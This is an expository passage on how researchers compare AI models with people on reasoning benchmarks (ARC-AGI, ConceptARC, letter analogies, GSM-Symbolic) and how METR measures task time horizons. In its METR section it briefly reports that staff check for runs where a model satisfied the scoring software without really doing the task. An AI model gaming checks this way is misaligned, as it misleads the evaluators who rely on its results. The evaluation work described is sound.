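The format of the puzzles also affects the comparison. A person can notice a symmetry or a closed shape at a glance, while a model reading rows of digits has to work out which cells are vertical neighbours. But a person who has understood the rule can still click on the wrong cell, and a large grid can have 900 cells. LeGris and colleagues gave participants tools for copying and filling areas to reduce these errors.

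Their comparison with AI also mixed the two formats. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet received only text, while one built on GPT-4o received both text and images. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* handles this more carefully by testing the same models on text and image versions of each task.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much presentation can change a comparison between people and models. They asked 153 people questions about images from ten benchmarks and gave the same questions to 20 models. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only six models beat them. The models and questions were the same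 in both comparisons. These were ordinary questions about pictures, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ARC puzzles.

### Recommendations for human baselines

Many benchmarks give too little information to judge such effects. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. They recommend testing people and models on the same items, with the same answer options and scoring. They also recommend reporting what participants saw, how long they had, how many answered each item and how much their answers agreed. If participants could not zoom in on small details, the paper should say that the display limited their score.

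*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, likewise calls for reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Reports should also list any differences between the human test and the AI test. If the summary score for humans is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model, the report should justify the choice.

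ARC Prize meets most of these requirements. It publishes its recruitment, pay and test conditions, and anyone can examine the human replays of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its weak point is how it summarizes human performance. A model's score on ARC-AGI-2 is the share of tasks it solved in one run, while the human score of 100% listed next to it is the share of tasks that at least two of up to ten people solved. The average human score on the same semi-private tasks would be a better match, but the available estimate of 53% was read off a chart.

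### Which human lines AI has crossed

The table compares the human results with the best model scores as of early December 2026. The task sets often differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Benchmark | Human line | Human result | Best model result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd worker, two attempts | 60.2%, public tasks | 98.5%, semi-private | Yes, by December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of two individual testers | 98%, private tasks | 98.5%, semi-private | About level |
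| ARC-AGI-1 | Both testers' answers combined | 100%, private tasks | 98.5%, semi-private | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester | 53% to 75%, depending on the method | 95.8%, semi-private | Yes, by early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solved by at least two people | 100% | 95.8%, semi-private | No |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best individual | Not measured | 95.8%, semi-private | Unknown |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Average tester | About 48%, public games | 81.2% standard harness, 100% provider adapter | Very likely, by September 2026 |
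| ARC-AGI-3 | Median successful player | 100% | 81.2% standard harness, 100% provider adapter | With the provider adapter only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best first attempt on each level | Above the 100% baseline | Not reported on this scale | Unknown |

The leading models score far above the average person on the two grid benchmarks. Chollet and colleagues report that the two original ARC-AGI-1 testers solved every private task between them. No model has a perfect score on either benchmark, and the gap on ARC-AGI-2 is about five tasks out of 120. Nobody knows how the best individual would do on that set, because each tester saw only a small part of the task pool.

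ARC-AGI-3 is the only ARC-AGI generation on which a model has matched the pooled human result. To score 100% with the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete every level of all 55 semi-private games, which the average person would not come close to doing. Because extra credit is limited, the score can't be used to compare the models with the best first-time players. No study has measured how people would do after practising on as many similar games as a model may have seen.

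## Whether correct answers come from the intended rule

The comparisons with people count correct answers, and a correct answer can mislead in two ways. The model may have trained on the benchmark's tasks or similar ones, which is called contamination and makes the test less novel than it looks. It may also have used a *shortcut*, a rule that gives the right output in the cases tested but differs from the rule the designers had in mind. A shortcut can work even on a completely new puzzle, but it fails when the two rules give different outputs.

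### Practice on similar puzzles

A private test set protects against memorised answers, but less well against practice on similar puzzles. A model that had only memorised the public ARC-AGI puzzles gained little on the hidden ones, because each has its own rule. A reasoning model, however, can adapt what it has learned to somewhat different puzzles. Chollet and colleagues call this effect "knowledge overfitting", and it can occur even if the hidden puzzles have not leaked.

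Gemini 3 Deep Think's training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material. In one test, the prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Both match the colours ARC-AGI uses to display those digits. Two different colours picked at random from ARC-AGI's ten would both be right about once in 90 tries.

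That finding is weaker evidence about the score. The colour code is public, so a model can learn it without seeing a hidden task. Chollet and colleagues believe such training helped models on both grid benchmarks, but they could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it helped.

A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much contamination raises scores. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public puzzles with ten punctuation marks, which leaves the logic unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. The effect of contamination could be smaller than these drops, because the model may have scored lower simply because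 models have read far more tables of digits than tables of punctuation marks. It could also be larger, because the experiment can't detect training that helps with both versions.

The public ARC-AGI-3 games raise the same problem. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents, but warns that a model could still recognise a game from its appearance or its responses to moves. The near-perfect scores on the semi-private games are better evidence of adaptation, although training on invented games could have contributed to those scores too.

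### Asking models for their rule

ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, is better suited to detecting shortcuts. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten tasks for each concept and three test inputs for each task. The designers kept the puzzles simple and varied the setting, so a solver that understands a concept should succeed on most of the tasks for it. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) reported that people did much better than GPT-4, and that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did substantially worse than the text version.

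Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 on all 480 test inputs. Each model had to give the output grid and describe its rule in words. The team sorted the rules into three groups. An *intended* rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. The team compared these rules with ones written by people in the 2023 study, who saw the puzzles as images.

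In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a participant described the rule that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but treats an arbitrary colour code as a quantity, and it gave the wrong output on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent values and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

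The table shows the results when the models could also run Python code. The last three columns divide up the correct grids only.

| Solver | Format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
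| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| People | Images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The human row leaves out 18.8% of correct grids, for which the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. With text input, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people. When only correct grids with an intended rule are counted, o3 scores 55% and people score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended ones. People therefore probably did better than o3 on this measure, but the data do not prove it.

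When tasks are presented as images, accuracy underestimates how much the models understood. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs, whether or not its grid was correct, but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. None of the three models solved more than 7% without Python, which let them use image-processing software.

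A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's own output grid in more than 90% of cases, but a model could still have used a different rule from the one it stated. When the team gave each model 48 test inputs three times, the stated rule fell into the same group all three times in only a little over half of the cases. The proportion of rules in each group was stable, though, so the table describes the models' general tendencies better than their answers to any particular puzzle.

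### New puzzles on the same concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and 1,600 new tasks made with it. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. More test inputs make it harder for a wrong rule to succeed by luck.

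Eight open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. In the original, the answer to a counting task is usually a small bar of the right length. In the new set, the solver has to draw the count as coloured stripes over the input grid. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 33% on counting, 36% on "same and different" and 83% on finding the centre.

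Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of all test inputs but solved all ten inputs on only 23% of tasks. If it had either fully understood each rule or missed it completely, both figures would be about 63%. If its errors had fallen at random across inputs, it would have completed about 1% of tasks. The actual result lies between these, which fits a mixture of partial rules and careless application. Even a model that knew every rule but made a mistake on one input in ten would complete about 35% of tasks, so missing some of a task's inputs doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

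Another experiment shows more directly that shortcuts can come from having too few examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the three demonstrations of every task. It solved 18% of the test inputs and completed 2% of the tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved 77% and completed 58%, ahead of every reasoning model they tested. Extra demonstrations rule out more wrong rules, but these puzzles are supposed to measure the ability to learn from only a few.

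The researchers also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations, then checked whether tasks with something in common produced similar patterns. Tasks that required the same kind of action, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar patterns than tasks with different actions 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell only to 72% when they compared tasks that looked alike. For the 16 concepts it was 65%. The model therefore represents more than the appearance of the grids, although Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it uses these patterns to produce its answers.

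Neither study covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. Those models solve nearly all the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so fewer of their answers can come from shortcuts that fail on the test grid. It is still unknown how often their correct answers come from an unintended rule.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Letter-string analogies raise the same issue with simpler material. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people change *i j k l* to *i j k m*. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and people several kinds of analogy problem. GPT-3 matched or beat the people in most settings, which the researchers took as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy. But a language model's training text contains the alphabet many times, so the model might continue familiar sequences without using the rule "replace the last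 letter with the next one".

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the familiar material and keeping the rule. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) that a solver with a general procedure should do about as well under the new conditions, while one that relies on habits tied to the usual conditions should do worse. The models they tested, including GPT-4, did worse on the altered tasks but still better than chance on most of them, so both explanations were partly right.

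Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to letter strings. They reordered up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed people and models the new order. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. The difference between people and models was smaller on harder problems that changed several things at once, where people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%.

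Lewis and Mitchell also altered a version of Raven's matrices that uses digits instead of drawings. Moving the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on GPT-4 or people. So unfamiliar symbols are not always a problem for language models, which makes it slightly more likely that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to ARC-AGI's digits.

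In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets had mainly exposed a weakness in counting. To find the letter two places after *v* in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list of 26. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up positions, its accuracy rose to about 67% on problems with neighbouring letters and 50% on problems with steps of two, which was not significantly different from human performance. A second scrambled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

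In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave this test to newer models, with 600 problems for each step size. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
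| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 with code, 2024 | 67% | 50% |
| People, earlier study | – | 51.5% |

Lewis and Mitchell were right that the analogical skill of GPT-3 and GPT-4 was fragile. The finding no longer holds for language models in general, because four of the five newer models beat the human score on the harder problems. Webb and colleagues were at least partly right about counting, though counting less obviously explains GPT-4's trouble with the moved blank.

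The new results come from a single scrambled alphabet that has been public for years, so some contamination is possible. Long and colleagues also accepted only the intended answer, which may have made the weaker models look worse than they were. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% at repairing a faulty sequence with steps of two. GPT-4 with code had earlier failed all ten of its problems of that type, but all its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

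### School mathematics with altered details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. They used each template to generate 50 versions of the problem with different names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, so a system that had learned the method should do about equally well on every version.

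"GSM-Symbolic" tested 25 models on grade-school math problems with the names and numbers changed, and their scores varied from one version to another. For one small model, the gap between the best and worst sets of 100 questions was about 15 points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and 21 models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered versions. This pattern would appear if the original problems had been in the training data, but also if their numbers happened to be slightly easier, although the researchers chose similar ranges to avoid that. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, the drop was negligible.

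Mirzadeh and colleagues also added facts that seemed relevant but weren't. For example, a problem might ask how many rolls a baker made in a day and mention that five were slightly burnt. A solver that matches the wording to a familiar kind of problem might subtract the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and showing the models worked examples with similar distractions did not fix this. The researchers suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

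Models in 2026 are still sensitive to wording. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, from about 91%. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K. But typing errors can remove information needed to solve a problem, and they differ from changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant fact. The result is stronger evidence that GPT-5.4 has trouble with damaged text than that it can't follow the logic of a problem.

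The 2024 experiments remain good evidence that many models of the time depended on familiar problems, but the broad conclusion no longer holds. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new and required long arguments. Copying steps from known solutions can't plausibly explain that result.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

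Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well up to a certain size, and then their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems.

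Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test design had caused part of the collapse. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, so complete answers to the largest puzzles exceeded their output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the scoring still counted failures to solve them as errors. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, they wrote one.

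The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and output limits explain the zero scores on the longest puzzles. Rare mistakes also add up over long answers. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. But the eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves, which fits easily within the output limits, so failures at that size need another explanation. Lawsen's program test is not decisive, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have recalled the answer.

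The original finding now shows only that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand, and it is weak evidence about whether they could discover a rule. The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 show that the best models can now complete long sequences of moves, even in games whose rules they have to discover. These games are easier in one respect, because they show the result of every move, so a model can notice its mistakes.

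### Whether people would pass the same test

People also find rules that the designers did not intend. One letter-string problem uses an alphabet that begins *x y l k w* and turns *x k l y w* into *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Webb and colleagues found that valid alternative rules of this kind accounted for 46% of the errors GPT-4 made with code. The figure for people in Lewis and Mitchell's study was 39%.

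On ConceptARC, about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% for o3. The human figure is a minimum, because the team could not classify some of the rules people gave. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 19%. The true figure is probably much closer to 7%, since only about 9% of the rules that the team could classify were unintended or incorrect. The 2023 study collected no rules for wrong answers, so we can't tell from it how often people understood a puzzle but drew the grid incorrectly.

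The difference in format may favour people too. A person working from rows of digits, as the models did in the text condition, might also notice that the larger number always wins, or describe a shape as a set of neighbouring cells. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are arguing against inferring humanlike reasoning from a high score, and that this inference fails whatever people would do with digits.

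The standard also favours people, because the designers are human and "intended" means the rule that seemed natural to them. Some unintended rules are plainly worse than the intended ones. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape in an overlapping stack by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which would fail with slightly different shapes. Other unintended rules are closer to the intended idea. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini 2.5 Pro erased any magenta cell next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. This is a reasonable way to define "outside", and it works for a container of any shape. The rule would fail only if a magenta object outside the container were thick enough to have cells that touched no empty space.

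## Measuring pace by the length of tasks

A puzzle benchmark stops tracking progress once it is saturated, and its scores can't be compared directly with those on other benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, wanted one scale for both weak and strong models, so it measured tasks by how long they take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had been growing exponentially since 2019.

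### How METR calculates a time horizon

The researchers began with 170 tasks, all marked by software and mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

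Kwa and colleagues then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. For each of these tasks, they took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If two people need 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. For the 21 tasks without human times, they estimated the length themselves.

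Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for runs in which a model satisfied the scoring software without really doing the task. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, while *h* and β are numbers fitted to each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two minutes has the same effect on the odds of success as going from one hour to two hours.

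The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Alexander Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, writes the general formula as:

> horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1 ÷ *p* − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1 ÷ β). Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, but would complete about 23% of four-hour tasks.

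The gap is wide because tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always fails become rare only at much shorter lengths.

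Mistakes that build up over a long task would also produce a gap, but a smaller one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model that has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would halve with every additional *h* of task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured ratio is between a sixth and a quarter, so the risk per minute must also differ between tasks.

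A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR looks for work that people couldn't easily divide up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another problem, so it doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task.

### The trend since 2019

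To measure the pace, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They suspected that the pace had increased in 2024.

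METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Using the new set, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Part of this drop came from the change in tasks. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and both changes shorten the calculated doubling time.

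*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives the latest figures. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

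| Analysis | Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | 207 days | 166–240 days |
| Original task set | Since 2023 | 170 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| Original task set | Since 2024 | 170 | 109 days | – |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 228 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 228 | 89 days | – |
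| Kinniment and colleagues | To November 2026 | Longer tasks added | About 110 days | – |

A doubling time of seven months means horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year, while one of 3.6 months means they grow tenfold. Most of that speed-up had already happened by the end of 2025. The November rate is slower than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models released since 2024, although the change of tasks could account for a difference of that size. The results suggest that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued through 2026, but they don't show that it increased again.

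The first and last figures alone give a rough check on the doubling time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model, and 27 hours in November 2026. This 27-fold increase is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given about a 47-fold increase.

The two methods give different results partly because the rough check relies on only two measurements, both uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting from 106 minutes gives 5.1 months. A line fitted through many models depends much less on any one of them. The two measurements also come from different task sets. If an hour of human work in the new set is harder for models than an hour in the old one, the 27-hour figure is too low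 to compare directly with the starting point.

### How reliable the figures are

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

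METR's method leaves out people who failed a task, much as the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 leaves out players who didn't finish a level. METR did this because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that, and accounting for such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR may have given the harder tasks to its more skilled professionals, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they should relative to the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

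The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, because there are few tasks long enough to challenge them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. Barry found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR also likely overestimated the length of some of the longest tasks, which would inflate the best models' horizons.

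The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the result can depend on the method. In February 2026, METR estimated it at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When Barry changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the model's record had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

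METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours made with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update were meant to extend the range, so the 27-hour figure doesn't have quite the same problem, but it still depends on how accurately METR knows the length of tasks that take people several working days.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30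 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Early versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about four minutes, so later models could reach 30 minutes with relatively little improvement.

However, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on this set of tasks, even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading. Longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and researchers won't know until they test models on them.

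### A forecast overtaken within weeks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a careful extrapolation that quickly went out of date. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon a model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

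Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. One more doubling would reach Cotra's prediction for December, which was still ten months away. On 5 March Cotra called that prediction much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could find a way to measure them.

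METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the revised one. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have become about 75 hours by late November. The difference probably means 12 hours was too high, as Barry's checks suggest, or the new tasks are harder for their length. Cotra's revised guess was about tasks like those in the old set, so the November result doesn't settle whether it was right. Cotra correctly predicted that the old task set wouldn't be able to measure the strongest models.

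Forecasts further ahead are even less certain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models that fit the past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The assumed doubling time also makes a large difference. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, horizons would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in mid-2028 if they doubled every seven months, and in September 2027 if they doubled every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

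The measure may also become less meaningful for very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to share between people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller jobs. Cotra suggests that AI agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months, and people working on one part still benefit from understanding the whole.

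### Beyond well-defined software tasks

A model has no single time horizon, because horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, reports that horizons in mathematics were then similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

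The acceleration since 2024 may be similarly uneven. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found it mainly in measures of programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields and on METR's standard tasks, which makes all of them well suited to reinforcement learning.

Unlike most software work, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company or project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. An hour on METR's scale is therefore closer to an hour's work for a capable newcomer than for an experienced employee.

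Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that people will use. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of public software projects would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed the tests. A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, especially where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. A horizon also doesn't directly measure the effect on research productivity, and METR used other evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

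In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these differences make projections from METR's chart badly misleading. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because Naam compares the companies' data with horizons inferred from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and errors in that conversion could account for some of the gap.

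Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work difficult, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports using the trend somewhat beyond the tidiest tasks, though even the messiest ones in the set had answers that software could score.

### Long tasks and new rules

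Some of METR's tasks require abstract reasoning. In one that takes people 56 minutes, the solver must infer from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. This resembles a grid puzzle, with data files in place of coloured cells, but it also requires knowing how to program. METR then combines the result with those of many tasks that depend on other skills.

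A task can take people a long time because its rule is hard to find, or because it involves a lot of reading, typing and testing. Models can get better at the second kind of task without getting better at discovering rules. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs by GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in two of 32. Errors in reasoning or mental arithmetic were about equally common, with six for GPT-4 and seven for o1, although o1 was failing at harder tasks. Some of the growth in horizons therefore came from recovering better after mistakes, which also helps with puzzles but isn't the same as inferring a rule from a few examples.

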